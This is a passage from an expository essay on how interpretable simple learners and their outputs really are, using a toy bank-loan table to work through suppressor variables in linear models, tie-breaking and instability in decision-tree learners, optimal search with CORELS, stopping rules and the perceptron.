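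Finished linear models grow in the same way. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, accepts that people may lose their grasp of a linear model with many features, but thinks that this is true of every kind of model and doesn't count against linear ones. Combining models can make them harder to explain than adding features does. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) analyzes how much computation it takes to answer precise questions about why an ensemble, which combines several models to make one prediction, gave its answer. A computer can often answer such questions quickly for a single linear model, but the problem is already intractable for an ensemble of only two (NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case). This result is about computers and worst cases, and a loan officer may have no trouble with an ensemble of two small models. But a linear procedure can train two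 linear models one after the other as easily as one, so even a short list of familiar steps can produce a classifier that is hard to explain.

Other linear procedures become opaque halfway through. One common procedure starts with principal component analysis, which replaces the features with components that are weighted sums of all the features. The first component is the sum that varies most between cases, the next is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The learner keeps a few components and fits a linear discriminant, a weighted sum of those components that separates the class averages as far as possible relative to the spread within each class. With two classes, the discriminant's weights are proportional to those of least squares, so least squares can replace it here.

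At the second branch, the components are J + S and J − S, apart from a scaling factor. J + S varies three times as much, so a learner that keeps one component keeps this one, which counts how many of the two securities a person has. Least squares then gives a score of 1/24 + (J + S)/3, and with a threshold of 0.5 the bank lends only to people who have both. This rule makes two errors, where ordinary least squares makes one. Savings again have a positive weight, equal to that of a steady job, because the first stage doesn't use data on who repaid. It discards J − S for varying too little, which removes the information that the job mattered more.

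A loan officer could still work this out with two features. With two hundred, each component is a sum of two hundred terms, some positive and some negative, and usually nobody has a name for it. *A multimodal imaging–based integrative framework for HIV-associated cognitive impairment and treatment response* predicts cognitive outcomes from brain images, and one of its models computes principal components of principal components before the regression. The researchers point out that each coefficient gives the importance of a component, and that it is not obvious how much any original measurement contributes. They therefore carry the weights back through the layers to the original measurements. This helps rank the measurements, but the reader still has weights for correlated features, which can mislead as they did at the second branch.

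### A feature with a weight and no information

Weights can mislead even when every step is clear and the classifier is perfect. Suppose a bank looks at the balance of each applicant's current account. Thrifty applicants always have a thousand pounds left over and always repay, while the others have nothing left over and never repay. Some applicants have also received their wages this week, which add another thousand pounds. The balance in thousands of pounds is therefore x₁ = s + d, where s is 1 for thrifty applicants, d is 1 for those who have just received their wages, and both are otherwise 0. The bank also gets x₂ = d from payroll records.

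| Thrifty (s) | Just paid (d) | Balance (x₁) | Payroll (x₂) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not repaid |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | not repaid |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | repaid |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | repaid |

A balance of one thousand is ambiguous, because it may come from thrift or from wages. The payroll record alone is useless, since half of the applicants repaid whether or not they had just received their wages. Now take any weighted sum of the two:

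w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁(s + d) + w₂d = w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)d

The wages d drop out of the score if w₁ + w₂ = 0. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the score is exactly s and the classifier makes no errors. The two weights are equal in size, although one of the features has no connection with repayment. A loan officer who sees the −1 might well start to distrust people who have just received their wages.

Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. The example follows *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), where the two features are measurements of brain activity. One contains the signal of interest and a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other contains only the disturbance. Researchers often coloured brain maps by a classifier's weights and took the colours to show where a mental process takes place.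 The paper warns that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

A suppressor can also get a larger weight than the informative feature, with the same sign. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first feature averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the second, the suppressor, averages 0 in both. The noise in the two features is negatively correlated, so adding them cancels some of it. The best weighted sum gives the suppressor twice the weight of the first feature and has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first feature alone and 0.04 for the suppressor alone.

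Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the general rule for two features with normally distributed noise, when only the first feature differs between the classes. The best weights have the ratio

w₂/w₁ = −c × s₁/s₂

where s₁ and s₂ now stand for the standard deviations of the noise in the two features and c for the correlation between them. If the noise is uncorrelated, the suppressor gets no weight. Otherwise its weight depends entirely on the noise, and it can be as large as you like if s₂ is small enough.

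### Weights and patterns

Haufe and colleagues also propose a remedy. Instead of the weights, one can look at how strongly each feature varies together with the classifier's score. They call the resulting list of numbers an activation pattern. For a model with a single score it is proportional to

a = Cov(x, score) = Σw

where Σ contains the variances and covariances of the features. In the wages example, the payroll record gets 0, because it is unrelated to the score s, and the balance gets a positive number. The paper proves that every linear classifier has exactly one such pattern. Weights and patterns give the same picture only when the features are uncorrelated, as they are in the first loan table but, according to the paper, hardly ever in brain data.

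For least squares, the pattern equals the covariance of each feature with the outcome. At the bank's second branch, this makes a steady job three times as important as savings, and both count in the applicant's favour. The simple differences, 0.75 and 0.25, are in the same proportion. An officer could have found them by counting, one feature at a time, without training a classifier.

The pattern therefore shows what goes together with repayment, but it is a poor guide to how the bank's classifier uses an applicant's savings. An applicant at the second branch who wants to know how the classifier uses their savings needs the weight of −1/6. Neither number can replace the other, so a bank that publishes only one should make clear what it describes.

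Later work has extended the warning from weights to tools for explaining more complicated classifiers. Many of these tools give each feature an importance score. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested popular ones on artificial data for which the right answer was known, and many did badly when suppressors were present. Wilming and colleagues then analyzed mathematically how such tools handle the two-feature problem. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles the values of one feature and measures how much worse the predictions become. Like most of the other tools they analyzed, it gives the suppressor some importance whenever the noise is correlated, while the pattern gives it none.

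Whether this is a mistake depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues tentatively define it so that an important feature must have a statistical association with the outcome. By that definition, the payroll record is unimportant. But the classifier would get worse without it, and anyone who means only that by "important" can use permutation importance without error.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, reply that people want importance scores for purposes that require an association with the outcome. For example, if a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, a doctor may distrust a classifier that gives age a high score. But blood pressure rises with age, so the classifier may use age only to adjust for what blood pressure is normal for the patient. Similarly, a high weight on a protected characteristic such as gender could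 mean that the classifier is removing the effect of gender from another feature. They say that linear models and other supposedly interpretable classifiers have this problem too.

It also observes that the same weights would mean something different if the features were independent. In the wages example, weights of 1 and −1 would then indicate two separate pieces of evidence, one for repayment and one against. Nobody can tell the two situations apart by looking at the classifier, however simple it is. The difference is in the training data, and it shows up in XᵀX, which least squares computes along the way. Following the learner's steps therefore helps here, because a user who has seen the table of counts has the figures that reveal a suppressor, although most users would have to be told to look for one.

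Newer methods also use the training data. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, approximate a complicated classifier with a linear one near a single case, then use nearby training examples to convert the linear classifier's weights into a pattern. In a test problem with three features, one of them a suppressor, the usual tools gave the suppressor substantial importance and the new method gave it almost none. The method works only if enough training examples lie near the case.

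All these results rest on constructed examples or artificial data. They prove that a good linear classifier can have misleading weights, but they don't show how often bank data contain suppressors as strong as the payroll record. In *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017) call it well known that, for brain data at least, correlated features, noise and the large number of measurements make such weights hard to interpret.

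### Apples, oranges and hyperplanes

Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, attack the interpretability of linear models from another side. They ask what it means to add up quantities of different kinds. Their example is a rule that diagnoses cancer if

0.3 × (tumour size in mm²) + 0.4 × (shape measure) + 0.5 × (% growth since the last test) > 10

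Anyone can calculate this weighted sum, but Huber and colleagues doubt that a patient would agree to surgery because of it. Three apples and four oranges add up to seven fruits because both are fruit, but no common category covers size, shape and growth. The weights aren't comparable either, because they depend on the units. Growth, with a weight of 0.5, seems to matter more than size, with a weight of 0.3. But if the doctor measures the tumour in square centimetres, the weight for size becomes 30, and size seems to matter far more. Huber and colleagues call an explanation by such weights a "quasi-explanation". They accept linear models for features of one kind, such as the brightness of pixels, with reservations about correlation, and otherwise recommend decision trees and logical rules.

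Räz defends the usual view that linear models are highly interpretable, for four reasons. A linear model has a simple geometrical shape, a flat plane over the space of features (a hyperplane, if there are more than two). Each weight has an intuitive meaning, which is how strongly its feature counts in the sum. The features don't interact, so the output is the sum of their separate contributions. The same change in a feature changes the output by the same amount from any starting point, which is true of no other kind of model.

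The change of units is a good objection to ranking features by their weights, but not to the model. When the weight goes from 0.3 to 30, the number for the tumour's size is divided by 100, so every patient gets the same score as before. A model can also add apples and oranges if its weights convert them into a common unit. For example, a model of apartment prices that adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot is adding dollars to dollars. The objection to adding unlike things is stronger for the cancer rule, whose total is in points that have no meaning outside the rule. The loan scores are somewhere in between, because they are on the scale of repayment rates but one of them is negative.

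Räz's fourth reason also needs a qualification for classifiers, because Räz writes about models that predict a quantity. In the first loan table, savings always add 0.25 to the score, but they change the class only for people who have both a steady job and an earlier default. Everyone else stays on the same side of the threshold with or without savings. So an applicant who wants to know whether savings would help has to know about the other features too.

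The two sides disagree less than it seems. Räz distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the world with a model, and claims only the first for linear models. When Lipton objects that a weight can change its sign if somebody adds another feature, Räz agrees that this is a problem, but for the second kind of understanding. Suppressors are a problem for the second kind too. The weight of −1 describes exactly what the classifier does with the payroll record, and the mistake is to read it as a fact about borrowers. Huber and colleagues are thinking of doctors and patients, who mostly care about the tumour rather than the model.

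Räz also sets aside how training produces a model. That is reasonable for Räz's purposes, but it means the defence doesn't extend to the learner. At the second branch, all four of Räz's reasons apply to the classifier, and an officer can predict how the weight of −1/6 will affect any score. But the officer won't know why least squares produced that weight until somebody explains the comparison of like with like.

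### Does it help to show people the weights?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested what people gain from seeing inside a linear model. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants used a model to help them estimate apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. In the main design, some participants saw a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area) and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and the other half saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. On the apartments used to compare the groups, the two models gave the same predictions when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

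The two-feature model is easy to apply. It adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and subtracts $260,000. Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. In the test, they guessed what the model would predict for a new apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly better than everyone else at guessing the model's predictions, and those who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model were the worst. But people who saw the two-feature model's weights did not follow the model more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. Following it more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the model's estimates were more accurate than the participants' own.

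The last two apartments in the test were chosen to check whether people would notice the model's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model, which does not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, valued it at about $1.5 million. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not predicted whether seeing the weights would help people notice such a mistake.

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Effect of seeing the weights on the three-bathroom apartment |
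|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | people corrected the model less |
| 2 | 750 | prices scaled down to typical US levels | people corrected the model less |
| 3 | 1,000 | people gave their own estimate before they saw the model | no clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | corrected less without the warning, no clear difference with it |

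Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload makes people who are busy with the weights overlook the odd apartment. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, since a short warning removed the disadvantage. In the first two experiments, people may also have stuck too closely to their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who had seen the weights guessed that prediction more accurately, and because it was too high, their guesses were too high as well.

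The participants were lay people paid a few dollars to estimate prices, and a loan officer with years of practice might use the weights better. The experiments also used a finished model. Nobody explained to the participants how least squares had arrived at $350,000 per bathroom, so the results don't show whether explaining the training would have helped. It might have helped with one of the larger model's eight weights, which subtracted money for each additional room to allow for the correlation with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think some participants may have taken this for an error.

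The weights were certainly useful to the researchers themselves. They could see that the model gave a very high weight to additional bathrooms, so they knew what kind of apartment it would get wrong.

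## How the algorithm chooses what to do next

Least squares performs the same operations in the same order whatever the old loans look like. In most learning algorithms, the next step depends on the loans, so a person following the algorithm also has to understand its branching conditions.

The branching of a learner is different from the branches of a decision tree, though the two are easy to confuse. An applicant who goes through a finished tree answers questions about their own case, such as whether they have a steady job. The learner instead tests features. It compares a question about jobs with one about savings to find out which would sort the old loans better, and puts that one into the tree. The tree doesn't record the rejected questions, so nobody can tell from it whether the job question was better by a wide margin or by a single loan.

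1R follows the same steps whichever feature it selects, but in a tree learner the selected feature determines which groups of applicants the learner processes next. To understand this kind of branching condition, a user has to know what the learner compares, why the comparison helps to find a good classifier, and what happens in a tie.

### Growing a tree for the loan table

Learning algorithms usually build decision trees greedily. *Learning Decision Trees*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a learner that starts with all the examples, picks a question, divides the examples by the answer, and repeats this within each group. Each time, the learner picks the question that would give the best result if it could ask only one.

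CART, a greedy learner from 1984 that is still common, scores questions by Gini impurity. For a group in which a share p of the applicants repaid, the impurity is 2p(1 − p). This is the probability that two people drawn at random from the group, with the first put back before the second draw, have different outcomes. It is 0 if everyone had the same outcome and 0.5 if the group is evenly divided. A question's score is the average impurity of the two groups it creates, weighted by their size.

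In the loan table, three of the eight applicants repaid, so the impurity at the start is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 ≈ 0.469.

| Question | Group with "yes" | Group with "no" | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job (J) | 3 of 4 repaid: 0.375 | 0 of 4 repaid: 0 | 0.1875 |
| Savings (S) | 2 of 4 repaid: 0.5 | 1 of 4 repaid: 0.375 | 0.4375 |
| Earlier default (D) | 1 of 4 repaid: 0.375 | 2 of 4 repaid: 0.5 | 0.4375 |

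The job question clearly reduces impurity the most. None of the four people without a job repaid, so that group needs no further questions. Among the four with a job, savings and earlier default both reduce impurity from 0.375 to 0.25. If the learner chooses savings, it still needs the question about earlier default, and the result is the linear tree from the previous section. Building the whole tree takes six calculations, which a loan officer could do by hand.

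Counting errors, as 1R does, would show no progress at the second split, because splitting on either savings or earlier default removes none. The learner uses Gini impurity instead, which falls because one of the two new groups has only one outcome.

It is harder to explain why choosing the best single question at each step should lead to a good tree. The textbook shows how this can fail, using the game of matching pennies, in which a player tosses two coins and wins if they show the same side. A learner predicts wins from the first coin, the second coin and whether there is cheering. Suppose people cheer after 70% of wins and 30% of losses. Splitting the games by either coin alone leaves the impurity at 0.5, while splitting them by cheering lowers it to 0.42. The learner therefore chooses the question about cheering first, although the two coins together determine the result of every game.

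Greedy learners such as CART never undo a split, so a bad one near the top can take many further splits to repair (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019, *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*). *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) adds that the user cannot tell how far the result falls short of the best tree. According to comparisons cited in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025), greedy trees are on average one or two percentage points less accurate than the best trees, and up to ten points less accurate on some data sets. The justification for choosing splits greedily is that it is fast and usually works quite well.

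### When two features tie

Savings and earlier default tied at 0.25. A program typically breaks such a tie by choosing the column that comes first in the table or by picking one at random.

A better measure would not help, because having savings and having no earlier default play the same part in this table. If you swapped the two columns, and swapped "yes" with "no" in both, you would get the same eight loans back. Any measure calculated from the outcomes must therefore rate the two columns equally. Entropy, the other common measure of impurity, gives 0.5 for both.

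If the learner finishes the tree, both possible trees accept and reject the same people, so how it breaks the tie affects only the reasons for each decision. For example, Applicant 1 has a job, savings and no earlier default. One tree accepts this applicant for having a job and savings, the other for having a job and no earlier default.

The decisions can also differ if the bank limits the tree to two questions in a row. With savings as the second question, applicant 3, who repaid, ends up in the same group as applicant 4, who didn't. With earlier default as the second question, applicant 2, who also repaid, ends up in a group with applicant 4 instead. If the bank plays safe and refuses everyone in an evenly divided group, it refuses applicant 3 under the first tree and applicant 2 under the second.

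Applicant 2 would probably not accept "the default column comes before the savings column" as a reason. But the bank could choose a tie-break it can defend, such as preferring features that applicants can change. It would then ask about savings first, because applicants can't undo an earlier default.

### One loan more or less

A near tie causes similar trouble, because a few loans can determine which question the algorithm chooses. Suppose the bank loses applicant 2's file. The question about earlier defaults now separates the three remaining people with a job perfectly, so the algorithm chooses it over the question about savings, and the tree accepts only people with a job and no earlier default. If the bank loses applicant 3's file instead, the tree accepts only people with a job and savings, so in both cases it refuses applicants like the one whose file is missing.

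The first question is less likely to change, because having a job beat the other features by a wide margin. But if applicant 5 had repaid, all three features would tie at 0.375. One more repaid loan, to somebody with savings, an earlier default and no job, would then make savings the first question. The learner would compare features within different groups after that, so everything further down could change too.

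In *SIRUS*, Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019) measured this instability on 19 public data sets. They divided each data set into ten parts and trained every learner ten times, leaving out a different part each time, so any two training sets shared eight-ninths of their examples. They turned the trees into lists of rules and calculated the overlap between each pair of lists, from 0 (no rules in common) to 1 (the same rules). CART's average overlap was below 0.5 on 12 of the 19 data sets. It was 0.46 for German credit records and 0.21 for a set of breast tumours, but 1 for two other data sets, so greedy trees aren't always unstable. Bénard and colleagues also cite Leo Breiman, one of CART's inventors, who observed that removing 2–3% of the examples at random can lead to quite a different tree.

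These figures compare the trees' rules and don't show how many decisions changed. As the tie between savings and earlier default showed, two trees can contain different rules and still make the same decision about each person. The overlap also depends on how strictly one compares numerical thresholds. Two trees from separate samples almost never use exactly the same threshold, so Bénard and colleagues allowed only nine possible thresholds per feature, which divide the examples into ten groups of about equal size. A loan officer wouldn't mind if the income threshold rose from £20,100 one month to £20,150 the next, but would want an explanation if the tree stopped using income.

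### Ruling out all the other candidates

A learner can search for the best of all possible classifiers up to a certain size, instead of choosing greedily. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, which does this for rule lists. CORELS looks for the list that minimizes the share of examples misclassified plus a penalty for each rule.

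CORELS uses a method called branch and bound. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly extends lists by one rule in every possible way. For each unfinished list, it calculates a bound, which is a lower limit on the objective value of every extension. If the bound is at least as high as the objective value of the best complete list so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its extensions.

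The loan table illustrates this. Suppose each error adds 1 to a list's penalty and each rule adds 0.4. The best list so far is 1R's "if steady job, repaid; otherwise not repaid", with a penalty of 1.4. No list that starts with savings can do better. Two of the four people with savings repaid and two didn't, so the first rule makes two errors whatever it predicts. Later rules can't correct these errors, because the first rule that applies to a person determines that person's prediction. Every list that starts with savings therefore has a penalty of at least 2.4.

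| First condition | Errors of the first rule | Bound | Longer lists that start this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 1 | 1.4 | discard |
| No steady job | 0 | 0.4 | keep |
| Savings | 2 | 2.4 | discard |
| No savings | 1 | 1.4 | discard |
| Earlier default | 1 | 1.4 | discard |
| No earlier default | 2 | 2.4 | discard |

These six checks rule out 125 of the 150 lists with two or three conditions. One of the remaining 25 is: if no steady job, not repaid; otherwise, if savings, repaid; otherwise, if no earlier default, repaid; otherwise, not repaid. It makes no errors and has an objective value of 1.2, and no list has a lower one.

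CORELS gives the user a much better explanation of why the comparison helps than a greedy learner does. A greedy learner picks savings because that feature looks promising, whereas CORELS discards a list because the list and all its extensions are certain not to beat the best one found so far.

CORELS still breaks ties arbitrarily. Four lists have an objective value of 1.2. Two of them ask about savings before earlier defaults, and the other two ask about earlier defaults first. CORELS replaces its best list only when it finds a strictly better one, so it keeps the first of these it found. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) explains that the order of the search affects how long CORELS takes but not the lowest objective value it reaches. The order can also affect which of several equally good lists the user gets.

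The search also takes the penalty as given. If the penalty per rule were more than half an error, 1R's list would score best. An exact search can also be as sensitive to the data as a greedy one. Without applicant 2, the best list refuses everyone with an earlier default, just as the greedy tree did. On real data, CORELS can be very stable when the problem is small. Angelino and colleagues used it to predict whether people in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, using only age and number of earlier offences, and got the same list from all ten training sets. In other experiments, they found less agreement when they lowered the penalty and the lists grew longer.

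### Millions of justified decisions

Angelino and colleagues also ran CORELS on records of police searches in New York, to predict whether officers would find a weapon. There were 46 possible conditions. The penalty below is the share of examples that a rule must classify correctly to be worth including.

| Penalty per rule | Time to find the best list | Total time, including the proof | Bounds calculated |
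|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 70,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds | 7.5 million |
| 0.0025 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes | 150 million |

In the middle row, CORELS found the best list almost immediately and spent the rest of the time proving that no list was better. A person who checked one bound per second would need 87 days. For a larger version of the reoffending problem, with 122 conditions, CORELS examined 28 million unfinished lists in 36 seconds. Angelino and colleagues estimate that going through all lists with up to ten rules would take 21 million years without bounds.

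Greedy tree building makes a few loosely justified choices, while CORELS makes millions with a strict justification. Nobody could follow them all, but this may matter less than it seems, because a loan officer who sees why CORELS rules out lists that start with savings has understood the principle behind many of its other decisions. If an applicant proposes a different list, the officer can calculate its objective value and show that it is no lower than the chosen list's. The officer still has to trust that the program applied the principle correctly every time.

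However, CORELS needs several kinds of bound to be fast, and a user would have to understand each of them. One of the most useful is simple. If two people have the same features but different outcomes, any classifier will be wrong about one of them, so CORELS can add this unavoidable error to the bound in advance. When Angelino and colleagues switched this bound off for the reoffending problem, the search was far from finished after two hours.

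### Optimal trees, and searches that run out of time

Trees are harder to search than lists because each split creates two new places to continue. For ten yes-or-no features, Hu and colleagues count about 8.3 million rule lists up to depth four, but 9.3 × 10²⁰ trees. With twenty features, the number of trees rises to 9.2 × 10²⁸.

Lin and colleagues' tree learner, GOSDT, therefore divides the problem into smaller ones. For the loan table, these would include finding the best tree for people with a job and the best tree for people without one. It stores each solution and reuses it when the same group comes up again. As Babbar and colleagues explain, such a search also keeps an upper bound for each group, a cost that its best tree won't exceed. Savings can't be the best first question if the lower bounds for the two groups it creates add up to more than the upper bounds for the two groups created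 by a question about jobs.

A program can remove some candidates before the search starts. For example, it could sort the old loans by income and skip any threshold between two neighbours who both repaid, because that threshold would separate two people with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues proved that this can make the result worse, and gave an example in which accuracy falls from 93.5% to 92.2%. The program still reports an optimal tree, but the tree is only the best of those that remained.

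*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) called it a lofty goal to find optimal trees as fast as CART builds its greedy ones. Researchers have made a lot of progress since then, mostly on small trees. In *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees*, van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović (2026) compared 18 ways of choosing which candidate to examine next. With at most three questions in a row, their program finished on all 16 of their classification data sets, in 36 seconds or less. With deeper trees, almost every search reached the 15-minute limit. GOSDT, another optimal learner, ran out of memory on all the full data sets because it needed a separate yes-or-no feature for every possible threshold. In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026), the optimal learner STreeD returned no trees with more than four questions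 in a row within ten minutes per run, unless it first reduced the number of features and examples. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) reports a search that ran out of memory on its two largest data sets before it could prove its trees optimal.

A search that stops early usually returns the best tree it has found so far. That tree no longer has a strict justification, because the program hasn't ruled out the remaining candidates, and the result depends on the order in which the program examined them. Van der Linden and colleagues compared several orders of one type on trees with up to six questions in a row, and a random order found good trees soonest.

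Babbar and colleagues combine the two approaches in a learner called SPLIT. It searches thoroughly for the first few questions and assumes greedy choices below them, because they found that greedy choices lower accuracy near the top of a tree but have very little effect near the bottom. This makes it over 100 times faster than fully optimal methods, with almost the same accuracy. It is also a sensible compromise for users, since the first questions affect the most applicants and are the best justified.

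### Choices made at random

Some learners make random choices by design. A random forest trains hundreds of trees and combines their predictions. Each tree gets a random sample of the examples, and at each split the learner considers only a random selection of the features. This makes the trees differ, so their mistakes partly cancel out.

Suppose a forest for the loan table draws two of the three features for each split and trains every tree on all the applicants. The draw for the first question includes jobs two times out of three, and jobs always win when they are drawn. So about two-thirds of the trees start with jobs, and the rest start with savings or earlier default. If a loan officer asks why a particular tree starts with savings, the only answer is that jobs weren't in the draw. But there is a good reason why two-thirds of the trees start with jobs, which is that jobs beat both other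 features.

SIRUS, the learner that Bénard and colleagues developed, uses this. It grows thousands of random trees and keeps the rules that appear in more than a certain share of them. It adds trees until a second run on the same data would share 95% of its rules on average, which typically takes ten times as many trees as an ordinary forest. In the stability test, its overlap was between 0.55 and 0.87 on all 19 data sets, including 0.66 for the German credit records and 0.70 for the breast tumours. RuleFit and Node harvest, which also extract rules from random trees, can give quite different lists when run twice on the same data.

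A user of SIRUS probably needs to know only the distribution. People accept an opinion poll without asking why the pollster called one household and not another, because a different sample would have given nearly the same result. Similarly, a loan officer can understand why SIRUS kept a rule without knowing the individual draws.

A single random search has no such averaging, but it can still be fairly stable, and even more stable than a learner without any randomness. Bayesian Rule Lists, which changes its list at random as it searches, had a higher overlap than CART, which makes no random choices, on 12 of the 18 data sets for which Bénard and colleagues report both.

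The designer of a neural network chooses the distribution of the random values that training starts from, but usually can't say what distribution of classifiers will result.

Even knowing the whole distribution may not satisfy the person being classified. Suppose a coin toss decides between savings and earlier default in the tree with only two questions in a row. Applicant 2 could know that the chances were equal and exactly how the learner works, and still have no reason for being the one refused. Using column order instead would give the same result every time, but no better reason. The bank can at least find out whom this affects by running the learner several times with different random numbers or column orders and noting whose decision changes. It could then truthfully tell those applicants that its old loans don't settle their case, and have a loan officer decide.

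## When the algorithm stops, and whether users can see why

Least squares stops after its last instruction. A learner that repeats steps also needs a stopping condition, and the designer's choice of condition partly determines the classifier. The bank gets the rule the learner had reached when it stopped, and a few more rounds might have produced a different one.

### Six reasons for stopping

| The learner stops because | Example | What the reason concerns |
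|---|---|---|
| nothing is left to do | every group in the tree has only one outcome | the old loans |
| no errors remain | a linear model gets all eight applicants right | the old loans |
| no better result exists | CORELS has ruled out all other lists | the old loans, and the bank's penalty for long lists |
| improvement has fallen below a tolerance | the last step hardly changed the weights | usually only the computation |
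| error on held-out data has begun to rise | the rule gets worse on loans that the designer kept out of training | future loans |
| the budget is spent | fifteen minutes are over | only the computation |

A loan officer can easily explain reasons for stopping that are based on the old loans, but those reasons aren't always good. Google's tutorial *Overfitting and pruning* points out that if the data are noisy, a tree that grows until it makes no errors on them does poorly on new cases. Only one item in the table, held-out data, bears directly on future applicants.

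A tolerance can be meaningful to a loan officer if the designer states it in loans, such as "Stop when another question would correct fewer than one loan in a hundred." But such a rule can stop the learner too soon. On the loan table, a learner that required every question to reduce errors would stop after the question about jobs, because correcting the last error takes both remaining questions.

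The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives this as a reason why growing the whole tree and then pruning it often works better than stopping early. In the game of matching pennies, a learner that stops early keeps the needless question about cheering, whereas pruning can remove it once the tree also asks about both coins.

Many programs use several stopping conditions at once, such as a tolerance and a time limit, so the user needs to know which one ended the run.

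### Limits on the size of a tree

A depth limit caps the number of questions in a row. The loan table shows how much this limit can matter if the bank refuses everyone in an evenly divided group.

| Questions allowed in a row | Accepted, if savings come second | Accepted, if earlier default comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

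The middle row is the case from the previous section, where the tie between savings and earlier default decides whether the bank refuses applicant 3 or applicant 2. With any other limit in the table, the tie affects nobody. So neither the stopping rule nor the tie explains the refusal by itself. If the tree asks about savings second, applicant 3 gets the loan with a limit of one or three questions, but not two. The officer can truthfully tell applicant 3 that the tree was only allowed two questions, but that doesn't explain why the limit was two.

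Another common limit is a minimum number of examples, which is five by default in YDF, Google's library for decision trees. The minimum could apply to the group being split or to the groups a split creates. If it applies to the group being split, the learner uses the question about jobs to split the eight applicants into two groups of four, then stops with 1R's rule. If it applies to the new groups, the learner can't split at all, because every question divides the applicants into four and four. The resulting classifier refuses everybody, since most of the applicants didn't repay.

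Limits like these are easier to defend if the designer chooses them by their results. In the method Google's tutorial describes, the designer divides the examples into, say, ten groups. For each combination of limits, the designer trains a tree on nine groups and tests it on the tenth, repeating this until every group has been the test group. The designer then keeps the combination with the best average and trains the final tree on all the examples. The tutorial's example has six depth limits and four minimum sizes, so with ten groups the designer trains 240 trees to choose the two limits. The officer can then give applicant 3 a reason about lending, that trees with two questions in a row did best on loans not used to train them, although the applicant will never see the 240 trees behind that reason.

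### The perceptron

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, learns a linear model by correcting one mistake at a time, and stops when it gets through the whole table without a mistake. The weights and the bias (a fixed amount, like the intercept in least squares) start at zero. The learner repeatedly goes through the applicants in order. For each one, it adds up the bias and the weights of the features the person has, and predicts "repaid" if the sum is positive. After a mistake, it adds 1 to the bias and to each of those weights if the person repaid, or subtracts 1 from each if they didn't.

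In the first pass, the sum for applicant 1 is 0, so the learner wrongly predicts "not repaid". It raises the weights for a job and for savings to 1, and the bias too. It then predicts applicants 2 and 3 correctly. Applicant 4 has a job and an earlier default, which gives a sum of 2, so the learner wrongly predicts "repaid" and lowers weights. It lowers weights again after applicant 5.

| Pass | Mistakes on applicants | J, S, D and bias after the pass | Errors this rule makes on the table |
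|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 5 | 0, 0, −1, −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 5 | 1, 0, −1, −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 1, −2, −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 5 | 1, 1, −2, −2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1, 5 | 2, 1, −2, −2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2, 4 | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 2 |
| 7 | 2, 4, 5 | 2, 2, −2, −3 | 2 |
| 8 | 2, 5 | 3, 2, −1, −3 | 1 |
| 9 | 3, 4 | 3, 2, −2, −3 | 2 |
| 10 | 2, 4 | 3, 3, −2, −3 | 1 |
| 11 | 3, 5 | 4, 2, −2, −3 | 0 |
| 12 | none | 4, 2, −2, −3 | 0 |

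The learner makes 25 corrections in eleven passes. A twelfth pass changes nothing but is needed to detect that learning has finished. *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (2025) proves the perceptron's convergence in a form that a computer can check, and the proof has to account for this extra pass explicitly.

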